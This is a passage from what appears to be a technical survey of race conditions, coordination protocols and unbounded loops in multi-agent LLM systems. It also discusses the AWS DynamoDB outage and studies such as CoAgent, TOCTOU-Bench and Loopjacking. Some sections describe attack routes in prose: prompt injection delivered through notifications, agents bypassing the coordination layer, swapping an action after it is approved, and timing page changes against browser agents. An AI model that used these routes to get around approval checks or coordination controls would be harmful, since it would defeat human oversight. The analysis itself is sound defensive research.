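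Other researchers have noticed the mismatch. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that several of its failure kinds, such as repeated steps, assume a shared process. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, also wants better concurrency control for agents, but says concurrency failures are "largely absent" from such taxonomies because today's benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state. The 36.9% therefore can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. They may be rare, or the tests may not provoke them. Lyu and colleagues also cite the figure and say it includes agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other, but that is not one of MAST's 14 failure kinds.

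Two of the other counts come from Silo-Bench, a coordination benchmark by a team that overlaps with Yang and colleagues. Submitting an answer too early accounts for 37.2% of its failures, and failing to agree accounts for 29.9%. Submitting before the other agents' information has arrived is plausibly an ordering problem. Failing to agree may also be one, or the agents may have reasoned differently from the same facts.

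The paper's strongest evidence comes from CAID, a system of coding agents. A team of agents scored 63.3% when each worked in its own copy of the files and the system checked the results as it merged them. A team sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, below the 57.2% of a single agent. Two other comparisons are weaker evidence. The coding system CodeR solved 22% of its problems with a graph that sets the order of tasks and 10% without it, but removing the graph also removes the plan. MegaAgent took 800 seconds with parallel scheduling and 4,505 without, which shows that parallel work is faster but is not evidence that it causes errors.

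Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changeable state during long periods of inference. Within those limits the argument is sound, and CAID suggests that the effect can be large enough to cancel the benefit of having a team. We still lack a count of how often this happens. Yang and colleagues ask for benchmarks that vary how much agents compete for the same objects, since an overall success rate doesn't show whether a stale read caused a given failure.

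### The AWS outage of October 2025

A race between two ordinary programs, with no language model involved, disrupted much of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the race. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Its customers find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently from different locations, so updates continue if one fails.

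Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Then it works through the service's directory entries one by one. On the night of the outage, this happened:

1. The first Enactor checked its plan, correctly found it to be newer, and started. Unusual delays then held it up, and it had to retry several entries.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor picked up one of them and quickly applied it to every entry.
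3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached the main entry for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and with it every address in the main entry.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs lost the ability to find DynamoDB in that region. The automation couldn't repair the entry because the deletion had left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply a new plan. Engineers restored the directory by hand at 2:25 a.m.

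Both Enactors had followed their rules, and running them one after the other, in either order, would have been harmless. If the first had finished before the second began, the newer plan would have replaced the older. If the first had begun after the second finished, its check would have stopped it. Each Enactor also wrote every entry in a single transaction, so no entry held a mixture of two plans. But each Enactor made its check only once, at the start, rather than as part of each write. An obvious remedy is to compare the plans' ages inside the transaction that replaces one with the other. AWS says only that it will fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans, and that it has switched off the automation worldwide until then. The delay was an accident here, but an attacker who could cause one could exploit the same gap between check and use.

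The outage continued long after the directory was back because of another failure, which was more like the unstable loops in the previous section. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, has a manager that must regularly renew a lease on each physical server. Many leases had expired during the night. When the manager tried to renew them all at once, the work took so long that renewals timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the manager. EC2 didn't fully recover until 1:50 p.m.

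### Giving each agent its own part or its own copy

Letting only one agent work at a time is the surest way to prevent all this, but it gives up the speed of parallel agents.

Write partitioning gives each agent its own set of objects to change. Claude Code's agent teams do this by prompting agents to work on separate files. This prevents lost updates, but it does not prevent the Kubernetes failure, because the two agents there never wrote to the same object. The repair agent changed existing deployments, and the canary agent created a new one. Each relied on reading something the other was about to write. Partitioning also requires someone to know in advance what each agent will need to change, but agents often find that out as they go.

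With fork and merge, each agent works on its own copy and a later step combines the copies. The worktrees in Claude Code support this, and CAID's result suggests that it suits code well. The merge is the difficult part, because an automatic text merge detects when two agents have changed the same lines, but not when one has renamed a function that the other calls from a different file. Running the tests after the merge would catch that error if a test covers it. Some data types allow copies to merge automatically without conflict, but only for operations whose order doesn't matter, such as adding items to a set. A running cluster or a production database usually can't be forked, because its users and side effects exist only once.

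### Locks, retries and compensation

Databases mostly rely on two other methods. In two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps them until its task is complete. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same object, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock on it, no other agent can hold any lock on it.

Lyu and colleagues replayed the Kubernetes case with locks. Both agents started by reading widely. The repair agent then needed an exclusive lock on geo, which the canary agent had read, and the canary agent needed to add to the list that the repair agent had read. After about 16 seconds the agents were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The software broke the deadlock by undoing the canary agent's work and restarting that agent, which then had to wait again until the repair agent had finished. The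 run produced a correct result but took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents took turns.

Under optimistic control, an agent works without locks, keeps its changes in a private buffer, and checks at the end whether anything it read has changed. If nothing has, its changes take effect together. Otherwise it discards them and starts again. In the Kubernetes case, the canary agent had read the whole cluster at the start, so each of the three repairs counted as a conflict. It threw away about 32 seconds of work, nearly all still valid, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

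Both methods also depend on features that live systems lack. Optimistic control needs a private buffer for writes, but an agent debugging a cluster has to run a command for real to see what it does. Locking needs a way to undo the writes of an agent aborted to break a deadlock.

Compensation pairs each action with an inverse that undoes it afterwards. If an agent has raised a service from three copies to five, the inverse sets it back to three. Some actions, such as emailing a customer or making a payment, have no inverse. Others have one only if somebody prepares it in time. For example, restoring a deleted database requires a backup made before the deletion.

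### CoAgent's protocol

CoAgent is a software layer between the agents and the system they work on, and every tool call passes through it. Unlike a database transaction, a language model can read about a conflict, judge whether the conflict affects its plan, and repair only the affected part. CoAgent combines this ability with compensation.

CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch. The agents all start at once, but the run should end as if they had worked one after another in order of rank.

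With **filtered reads**, an agent sees what lower-ranked agents have written so far, but not what higher-ranked agents have written. For files, CoAgent keeps a copy of each version and returns the one the agent is allowed to see. For things it can't copy, such as the list of running programs, it records the list after every change. If neither is possible, it undoes the higher-ranked writes, runs the read, and notifies the agents whose writes it undid, which then decide whether to make them again.

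In CoAgent, writes take effect immediately. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked one has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the higher-ranked agent's prompt before its next step. That agent may keep, change or withdraw its work. If it had already finished, the notice reopens its task.

**Undoing misplaced writes.** When an earlier-ranked agent writes to an object after a later-ranked one, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked write, applies the earlier-ranked one, and then reapplies the later-ranked one, without querying either model. If the later-ranked write replaces the whole value regardless of what was there, CoAgent only records the earlier-ranked write, since nothing needs to be redone.

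**Registered inverses.** Each reversible tool has one part that saves whatever is needed to reverse its action, a second that performs the action, and a third, the inverse, that reverses it. A tool without an inverse can't run until every lower-ranked agent has finished for good.

The preset order is necessary because notifications alone can keep agents correcting their writes forever. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 16, one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$, and another must set $y$ to half of $x$. Both read 16 and write 8. If each agent hears of the other's write, both correct their results to 4, then to 2, and so on without end. If the first agent ranks lower, it never hears of the second one's writes, so $x$ stays at 8. The second agent learns that $x$ is now 8, sets $y$ to 4 and stops, which gives the same result as if the first agent had finished before the second started.

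In CoAgent's replay of the Kubernetes case, which runs on a different clock from the table above, the repair agent had the lower rank. It changed geo's image after 15.7 seconds, and CoAgent notified the canary agent. The canary agent read the image again, found that only the canary's own image depended on it, and corrected that with one command, 6.4 seconds after geo changed. The repair agent's list still omitted the canary, which was correct in this order because the canary agent's turn came later.

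Lyu and colleagues have another model, the ToolSmith, write the tools and state what each one reads and writes. The ToolSmith may inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 cluster-repair tasks it built 25 tools, and all 12 that changed anything had a working inverse. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents that typed commands freely. Lyu and colleagues attribute this difference to the tools serving as a checklist of what to look at, so the difference isn't evidence for the protocol itself.

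### Comparing the methods

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, five from office work and five from cluster repair, with ten trials of each pair. A trial passed if its outcome matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Average speed, compared with taking turns | Time in the Kubernetes case | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|---|
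| Taking turns | 1 | 50.2 s | right |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s | bad |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | right |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s | right |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | right |

Without coordination, only 13% of the trials passed. Locking and optimistic control raised the pass rate sharply but lost nearly all the speedup from running agents concurrently. Under locking, agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial. Optimistic control discarded an agent's work an average of 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as taking turns, compared with 1.15 times for CoAgent. CoAgent's pass rate was about 5% below that of taking turns, because in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

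The original tasks never competed for anything, and Lyu and colleagues wrote a second task for each one specifically to cause a conflict. The 13% therefore doesn't mean that uncoordinated agents usually fail. Each trial had only two agents, and every agent ran on the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash. With more agents, each change could set off more notifications, and reading them might take more work.

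The comparison may also somewhat understate how well locking can perform. An agent aborted to break a deadlock had to restart with an empty context and relearn everything. An agent that kept its notes and reread only what had changed might restart faster. That is part of what CoAgent does, so it supports the idea of selective repair even if CoAgent's measured advantage is too large.

Khan measured much lower overhead for prevention. A form of optimistic control added about 8% to the tokens on one workload and had no clear overhead on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One likely reason for the difference is how much work an agent has to repeat. Khan treats a single cycle of reading, generating and writing as one operation, whereas Lyu and colleagues discard a whole task. An operator who uses optimistic control can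 therefore save many tokens by checking for conflicts after each step. However, an agent may need several steps to make a consistent change, and another agent could then read that change half-finished.

### What the proofs cover

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's runs are serializable once every agent has finished and no notification is outstanding. The proof rests on three assumptions. First, an agent that works alone succeeds at its task. Second, an agent acts on shared state only through registered tools, which read and write only what they declare, and it takes in every notification before its next action. Third, an agent that receives a notification correctly judges whether its plan is affected and repairs exactly what depended on the old value. The third assumption failed for the five misjudged notifications.

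Khan's proofs are more rigorous, because a program called Verus checked all 274 of their steps, but they cover less than one might expect from that number. They show that Khan's detectors report four kinds of conflict exactly when they occur as defined. One kind is a write based on a value that changed while the model was generating. The three systems that Khan ran with live models for comparison prevent only this kind, and one of them does so only if every operation writes something. When some operations didn't, that system failed to prevent 3% of cases on one workload. Khan verified protections against the other three kinds in separate programs. One of these programs also ran with live models, and it prevented the damage in all 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan.

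The proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which Khan acknowledges isn't true of real models. A detector can establish that the agent read an old value, but the record of one run isn't enough to determine whether the agent would have written something different if it had read the new one.

Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application, using an open bug report and the project's own test. So the problem occurs in software that people use, though one bug isn't enough to tell how often.

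Agents don't declare what they have read, which is a practical obstacle to optimistic control. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) addresses this with a server that holds the shared state and logs each agent's requests. If an agent tries to save a change after something in its log has changed, the server refuses, and the agent has to read again. Suppose one agent switches a project's database from PostgreSQL to SQLite while another writes a migration script for PostgreSQL. The server rejects the script, even though the two agents wrote to different objects. Tests with more than 427,000 rejected conflicts produced no lost updates.

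The machine-checked proofs for S-Bus apply to an abstract version of the algorithm, not to the running code, and only to reads the server can detect. On Khan's main workload, the server detected 26.1% of what an agent relied on in a single step. A log kept for the whole session covers more, but still less than 70% by Khan's corrected estimate. An agent may also rely on text it received some other way, and the server can't detect or protect those reads.

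S-Bus also shows that preventing lost updates doesn't guarantee a good result. When several agents wrote a single document together, a model acting as judge found contradictions in every document written with S-Bus and in 85.6% of those written without it. S-Bus preserved every contribution, including those that contradicted each other. Without it, other agents overwrote some of the contradictory passages.

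### A participant that breaks the rules

Lyu and colleagues tested only agents that were trying to cooperate, so we can only infer from CoAgent's rules how it would fare with a hostile participant.

A hostile agent could follow every rule and still do harm, because serializability concerns only the order of writes. If a low-ranked agent puts a malicious image on geo, CoAgent will notify the canary agent, which will copy it, and the run will still be serializable. An operator could reduce this risk by giving the least trusted agent the highest rank, so that the others never see its writes, but then its writes would be the ones that remain at the end.

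Notifications could also carry prompt injections, because a notice contains an object's new value, and the agent that wrote the value chose its text. CoAgent delivers the notice to exactly the agents that have relied on the object, when they are supposed to reconsider their plans. The 5% rate of misjudged notifications came from honest changes, so an attacker who words a value carefully could mislead agents more often.

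An agent with its own password for the cluster could bypass CoAgent. CoAgent would not detect the agent's changes, so it would not notify anyone. It would also miss changes made by legitimate programs outside the protocol, such as the shop's self-healing deployment service. If an attacker could get the ToolSmith to register a tool with a false list of what it writes, that tool's changes would also go undetected. A false inverse might be worse, since CoAgent runs inverses automatically.

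The easiest attack may be never to finish. The proof applies only once all agents are done, and a low-ranked agent that keeps changing a widely read object would keep reopening the tasks of every agent above it. Payments, emails and other actions without an inverse would wait indefinitely. The operator could set a deadline and expel any agent that misses it. If the inverses are genuine, the agents above it could still undo whatever they had built on its work, because CoAgent has held back their irreversible actions.

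## Races an attacker can win between check and use

An attacker who isn't an agent in the system can still exploit an agent's stale view by changing a single file at the right moment. Suppose the shop's agent has to deploy a new settings file. It reads the file, finds nothing wrong, plans for eight seconds, and then tells the deployment service to deploy the file with that name. During those eight seconds, the attacker replaces the file. The service deploys the replacement, which the agent has never read.

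In a check-to-use race, a state changes between the moment an agent checks it and the moment the agent acts on it. Security engineers call this TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". For example, an agent might check a file's contents and then use the file by name after an attacker has made that name refer to something else. Ordinary programs have the same weakness, but the gap between check and use is usually much shorter.

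Gaps between check and use occur between two tool calls, between when a browser agent views a page and when it clicks, and between a person's approval of an action and the action itself.

### Between two tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) is the first dedicated study of these races in language-model agents. They started from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts, and removed the tasks about prompt injection and those that need fewer than two tool calls. They labelled the remaining 66 by hand, counting a task as vulnerable if an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. The resulting benchmark is called TOCTOU-Bench.

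Researchers have tried a defence at each of three stages. Before the agent plans, prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. While the agent runs, a monitor compares its tool calls with a list of risky pairs, which GPT-4o drew up from the tools' descriptions, and halts the agent when it finds a match. The third defence combines a risky pair into one tool that makes both calls without returning to the model in between.

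| Defence | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Vulnerable plans, out of 66 | 55 | 53 |
| Monitor | Vulnerable sequences it detects | – | 25% of the reference sequences, 14% of the agent's own |
| Fused tools | Average gap between the two calls | 1.70 s | 0.07 s |
| All three | Executed runs with a vulnerability | 12% | 8% |

Only the fused tools made a large difference. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that rewriting achieved little because the tasks were already explicit and left the agent few choices. They attribute the monitor's poor results to its reliance on tool descriptions, since a human labeller also considers the user's request and the agent's plan. On the agent's own sequences, the monitor was only slightly better than guessing at distinguishing vulnerable sequences from safe ones (0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

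Fusing two calls saves time because the model no longer reads the first result before making the second call. This works when the second call follows mechanically from the first, as when a tool looks up an address and sends a message to it. It doesn't work for the settings file, because the model checks the file by reading it, and a fused tool would deploy it unread.

The final result is weak evidence. If each task ran once, 12% and 8% correspond to eight runs and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the total. It may include only the runs the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight. All the tests used one 2024 model, GPT-4o. The hand labels mark where a change could do harm, whether or not an attacker could have made it, and nobody attacked the agents in these tests.

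### Between a view of a page and a click

A browser agent looks at a web page, plans for several seconds, and then clicks on a page that may have changed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten popular open-source agents against this race in *Atomicity for Agents*. Their attacker owns the website but can't tamper with the agent, its model or its instructions, and the page has to keep working normally for human visitors.

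Nine of the 14 test cases used custom-built pages, and five used real websites. In the first group of cases, the layout changed, as when a subscription pop-up appeared exactly where the button for reading an article had been. In the second, the layout stayed the same but the information changed, as when a ticket rose from 500 to 700 dollars after the agent had decided to buy it for at most 600. In the third, something expired, such as a one-time password, and an agent that kept retrying too slowly could remain locked out.

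Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three withstood only the layout changes. These three select a button by its identity in the page's code, so if the button disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. This doesn't help if the price beside the button has changed. Most of the other seven click on screen coordinates, so they hit whatever is there at the time.

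The five real-website cases add less evidence than their number suggests, because two of them ask for the current price of a share or of Bitcoin. Both count an answer as wrong if the price moves before the answer arrives, so a person who took ten seconds to reply would also fail.

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence that records changes to the page's content and layout from the moment the agent looks at it. Just before the agent clicks, the defence checks this record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the click and alerts the user. They added it to one agent that had failed all 14 cases, ran each case ten times, and saw no failures. Merely warning the agent in its prompt that pages may change made no measurable difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each round, but harmless changes such as a new advertisement can also stop the agent. A hostile site could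 presumably keep an agent from doing anything by constantly changing the page.

The defence leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, compared with some 10 seconds of planning before.

### Between an approval and the action it permits

An approval can wait for minutes or hours before the system uses it, so an attacker doesn't need to be quick. Suppose a junior employee asks the shop's agent to pay a supplier 20 dollars, and a manager approves. Before the payment goes out, the employee changes the pending request to 2,000 dollars and a different account. If the software records that the manager approved the request but not which amount and account, it uses the stale approval to send 2,000 dollars to the new account.

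*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) reproduced this kind of substitution in released products, using mock payments. Agno AgentOS carried out the altered action in all seven qualifying releases. LangGraph Agent Server did so in 12 tested versions, but only when access rules let someone without permission to approve a task edit it while it was pending. Two versions of OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected the altered action because they record the exact call the person approved and compare it with the call about to run.

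The display can also be wrong from the start. One release of OpenClaw showed the approver only part of a command and then ran all of it. The next release compared the displayed text with the full command and refused to run it if they differed. Nothing changes between approval and execution here, so this isn't strictly a race, but Kumar groups it with the others because the person approves one action and the system performs another.

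Kumar chose these products because their approval systems differ, so the results don't indicate how common the flaw is. One researcher ran all the experiments, and nobody has independently reproduced them. The experiments do show that the flaw is avoidable, since the SDK can also pause, save and later resume a task without losing track of what the person approved.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and traces many such weaknesses to systems that check an authorisation once and never recheck it. One example is an agent's software checking tool descriptions only when it first connects. Rashidi also describes a flaw in older versions of Claude Code, since patched, that could let code from an untrusted project run before the user had agreed to trust it.

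### What a shorter gap is worth

Fused tools and last-moment page checks shorten the gap but don't close it. How much they help depends on when the change happens, whether an attacker or an accident causes it. For changes that arrive at random, the earlier formula for stale reads gives the chance of at least one in the gap, using a single object and the length of the gap as the time. The table assumes an average of one random change every ten seconds, or 0.1 per second, and compares this with an attacker who can detect the check and change the state within 20 milliseconds. Both the change rate and the attacker's response time are illustrative.

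| Gap | Length | Chance of a random change in the gap | Attacker who reacts in 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent planning a click | 10 s | 63% | succeeds |
| Two separate tool calls | 1.70 s | 16% | succeeds |
| Last page check to click | 0.13 s | 1.3% | succeeds |
| Two fused tool calls | 0.07 s | 0.7% | succeeds |

Fusing two tool calls reduces the risk from random changes by a factor of more than 20. It doesn't protect against an attacker who reacts to the check, because the remaining 0.07 seconds is more than three times as long as the attacker needs. An attacker who runs the service that the agent consults can see the agent's request arrive and may also be able to slow down the agent's next call.

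An attacker who can't detect the check has to guess when to change the page. Jiang and colleagues tested this on their defended agent, whose planning took an estimated 10 to 15 seconds. A page that always changed after 13 seconds hit the remaining gap in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one that changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds hit it in 3. Their simple model, which treats every planning time in that range as equally likely, predicts a rate of up to 0.13/5, or 2.6%. The measured rates were about a tenth of that.

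They conclude that an attack is impractical. That is reasonable for one visit by one agent, but with a 0.3% chance of success per visit, a page has an even chance of at least one success after about 230 visits. Many of the failed attempts would stop the agent and alert its user, which might expose the site. The trials don't cover a page that can detect a sign of the coming click, such as the mouse pointer arriving.

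Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared randomly timed changes with deliberately timed ones on a PostgreSQL database. In one set-up, a program reads a record, checks that the planned action is still safe, and writes the change as a separate step, typically within about 0.3 milliseconds. When other programs changed the records at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. When the test placed a change exactly between the check and the write, 45.5% did, which was every attempt in which that change was harmful and the same share as with no check at all.

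### Counting the possible orders

Ordinary testing tends to miss these races, since the number of possible orders grows quickly. If two agents take five steps each, their steps can interleave in

$$\frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252$$

different orders. With three such agents there are 756,756.

How many of the 252 orders do harm depends on the timing the attack requires. Suppose agent A checks a file in its second step and uses it in its third, and agent B replaces the file in its own third step. B's replacement falls between A's check and use in 60 of the orders, or 24%. If B must also restore the original in its fourth step, after A uses the file but before A's next step, only 18 orders remain, or 7%.

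Some failures happen only when the steps run in one exact order. If only one of the 252 orders causes the failure and each test picks an order at random, 100 tests have a 67% chance of missing it, and it takes about 750 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. Real tests may do worse, because the same agents tend to run at the same speeds on an idle test machine, so the same few orders repeat.

An attacker who can delay one of the agents doesn't have to wait for the right order of events to occur by chance. A test can reproduce this attack by pausing one agent between its check and its use, making the change, and then letting the agent continue. Zheng and colleagues used this method to find that a separate check stopped none of the harmful changes. Their tests with random timing had almost completely hidden this failure.

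### Making the check part of the action

An atomic operation removes the gap by checking and acting in one indivisible step. The agent's software sends a single request, such as "set the limit to 30 seconds if the record is still at version 17", instead of reading the record and then writing to it separately. If someone has changed the record, its version number will have changed too, and the database will reject the request. Kubernetes, Amazon's DynamoDB and many web services accept such conditional requests. For the settings file, the agent can specify a fixed version of the contents, so that replacing the file under the same name doesn't change what the service deploys.

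A version check also rejects writes after changes that don't matter. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a condition check, in which the database tests the facts that make an action safe as part of the write. For example, an agent may promote a data snapshot only if it has passed validation. A new audit entry changes the record's version but leaves the snapshot valid. They ran 16 such operations with a change forced between check and use.

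| Check | Unsafe writes, of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version of the record, inside the write | 0% | 80% |
| Safety conditions, inside the write | 0% | 0% |

The condition check looks perfect here because the tests covered only conditions its designers had written down. Zheng and colleagues then added five hazards outside that list, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three because it reacts to any change in the record, but it missed the two in which the change was in another table. A condition check is the better choice for an operator who can list everything that makes an action unsafe. Other operators may have to use a version check and accept that it will often stop the agent unnecessarily.

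Safety also depends on whether the language model or the surrounding software keeps track of the version number. In one set-up, the model copied the number into its request, and 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 44% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed. When the surrounding software stored the number instead, there were no unsafe writes. The models were small, and some copied almost perfectly, but there is no reason to leave this task to a model.

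After a refusal, agents that learned only that the version had changed and then read a possibly outdated copy of the data attempted the same unsafe action again in 48% of cases. Agents that learned which condition had failed and the current value did so in 1.6% of cases. The database would refuse these repeated attempts too, but they waste time and tokens.

### Approvals that cover one exact action

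An approval, like a version number, needs to be checked at the time of use. Kumar recommends storing a complete description of the action, including every argument, the destination and the requester's identity, and generating the approver's display from that description. Immediately before the action takes effect, the software compares the description with what is about to run. If they differ in any way that matters, it refuses the action. Otherwise, it marks the approval as used so it can't be reused.

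The state of the world can change even if the request doesn't. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) therefore checks both the exact request and the current state of the outside service at execution. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) applies this idea to agents recovering from a failed step. It ties an approved recovery plan to the state in which the software validated it, rejects the plan if that state has changed, and checks again before each operation.

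In tests by Tong and colleagues, approvals that fixed every detail lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 35 to 44 percentage points. Agents often don't know the details in advance, and a person who has to approve each correction may stop reading carefully.

A command can have an unexpected effect even when it exactly matches what the user approved. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) had Claude Code run an approved command to save changes to a repository, without altering its wording. The repository contained a script that runs automatically before each save and adds other changed files. In 9 of 20 runs, the save included a file the user hadn't meant to include. Wang then tied the approval cryptographically to the tool, the arguments, the session and several other details, but this made no significant difference, because none of those details had changed. The study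 is a working draft and covers only one product, with about 20 runs for each kind of failure, in repositories Wang had prepared. It still shows that a command's effect depends on the state around it. An approval would have to cover that state too, or the system would have to run the command somewhere an attacker can't alter.

### Services that can't check and act in one step

Browsers have no operation for clicking a button only if the page hasn't changed since the agent checked it. Scripts, timers and incoming data keep changing the page, and an outside program can't pause them. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent briefly freeze a small part of the page, or submit a click that takes effect only if a condition holds. Until a browser offers something like this, the page can still change between the agent's check and its click.

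The condition may also be stored in a different system from the record that the agent changes. If one service checks permissions and another holds the data, someone can revoke a permission after the first service approves a write but before the second performs it. When Zheng and colleagues forced this to happen, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe. Within a single database, a lock that both sides must take solves the problem, but two companies' services rarely share a lock. The service that holds the data could instead verify the permission as part of the write, if its owner builds that in.

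If the response to a payment or email request is lost, the agent can't determine whether the service acted, and retrying might repeat the payment or email. Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that makes a repeated request return the first result instead of acting again. Tong and colleagues tested their method with the payment service Stripe and the email service Resend, and all 210 of the main Stripe trials ended as they had predicted. For a service with neither idempotency keys nor atomic operations, their system can still send a request but won't retry automatically if the outcome is unclear.

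When the state changes constantly, the software can limit the age of an approval. *Approved Too Late* (2026) does this for systems that adjust themselves while they run. Its method estimates how long an approval will stay valid, and the system applies a safe fallback if the action would come later than that. The estimate concerns changes that the system goes through by itself, so an attacker who causes a faster change could invalidate an approval before the estimated time runs out.

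The remaining option is to check the result after the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a check that reads the state after an action and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The "unknown" result is necessary because some services take a while to show a change, and an agent that mistook the delay for a failure would repeat an action that had already worked. With such a check, the shop can find out that it has deployed the wrong settings file and restore the old one, but the check comes too late to stop a payment to the wrong account.

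## Loops that do not stop

An agent that can't tell whether an action worked will often try again. The model decides after each attempt whether to make another, so the run may continue until something outside the model ends it.

### How a loop keeps itself running

*When Agents Do Not Stop*, a study by Hou and colleagues, takes its main example from the open-source project Bisheng. One function in Bisheng passes requests to a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it works like this:

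1. The function sends the message history to the model.
2. It reads the code that tells it why the answer ended. If the answer ended with a tool call, the loop will run again.
3. If the tool is web search, the function adds the model's request and a tool message to the history.
4. It returns to step 1 with the longer history.

The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool. It usually does, but the function sets no maximum number of calls and no time limit. The "break" statement in the code ends only an inner loop over the tool calls in a single answer. If the model calls only some other tool, the program leaves the inner loop, stays in the outer one, and sends the model the same history again.

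Developers can easily overlook this loop because it sits inside the function that calls the model. From the rest of the program it looks like a single model call.

The growing history makes each round more expensive than the last. If the first prompt has $c$ tokens and each round adds $g$, then over $n$ rounds the model reads

$$nc + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per round, ten rounds come to 95,000 tokens and a hundred rounds to 5.45 million. That is 57 times as much for ten times as many rounds. Providers may charge less for text the model has already processed, but the total still grows faster than the number of rounds.

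The context window can stop such a loop by accident. If the window holds 200,000 tokens, the history in this example fills it after 196 rounds, and the next call fails. Software that shortens long conversations, as Codex does, removes this limit. Software that retries after every error may repeat the failed call.

### A search for loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues call a path like Bisheng's an infinite agentic loop. Such a path repeatedly triggers resource-intensive actions or enlarges the stored state, and it has no effective bound, meaning a limit that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on the model to end the loop. The name "infinite" is slightly misleading, since many of these loops end by themselves in most runs.

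Hou and colleagues wrote IAL-Scan, a program that looks for loops that do not stop by examining source code without running it. It first translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, changes of state and limits, because many agent loops don't look like loops in the code. In the framework LangGraph, for example, a developer defines a graph of steps, and a connection back to an earlier step creates a loop. IAL-Scan then looks for cycles that an agent can reach and checks whether a limit covers each one. A language model, GPT-5.5, discards the candidates that seem harmless, and two researchers review the rest.

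IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six loops had a limit that IAL-Scan had missed, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

Retries without a limit were the most common kind, with 17 cases. The project LiteRAG, for instance, asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't parse the plan or rejects it. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls, including one in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a demand for a real one to the history and calls the model again. In 14 cases, agents could chat with one another with no limit on turns.

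The researchers confirmed these failures by reading the code. They don't report running the projects, so the study doesn't show how often the loops fail to stop or what that costs.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, and the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues didn't measure recall, the proportion of all such loops that the scan finds. They compared IAL-Scan with two other methods, Codex and a plain GPT-5.5 prompt, which flagged 239 further places in the code. Seven of these were loops that IAL-Scan had missed. But this check covered only the 264 projects in which the scan had already found a candidate. Codex also timed out or hit an error in 75 of them, and the plain prompt read little more than a third of the files. The filtering step's results also vary between runs, and two repeats kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

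IAL-Scan handles only Python and eight frameworks, and it has trouble with stopping rules that depend on outside data. Hou and colleagues also exclude cases in which an agent makes no progress but the code shows no sign of it. The scan would presumably also miss a loop between agents in two separate projects, because neither project contains the whole loop.

### Limits that multiply

A system can have a limit at every level and still allow an enormous amount of work. Suppose that an orchestrator may take 10 turns and start 8 subagents in each. Every subagent may make 15 tool calls, and the software attempts each call up to 3 times. The total is

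$$10 \times 8 \times 15 \times 3 = 3{,}600$$

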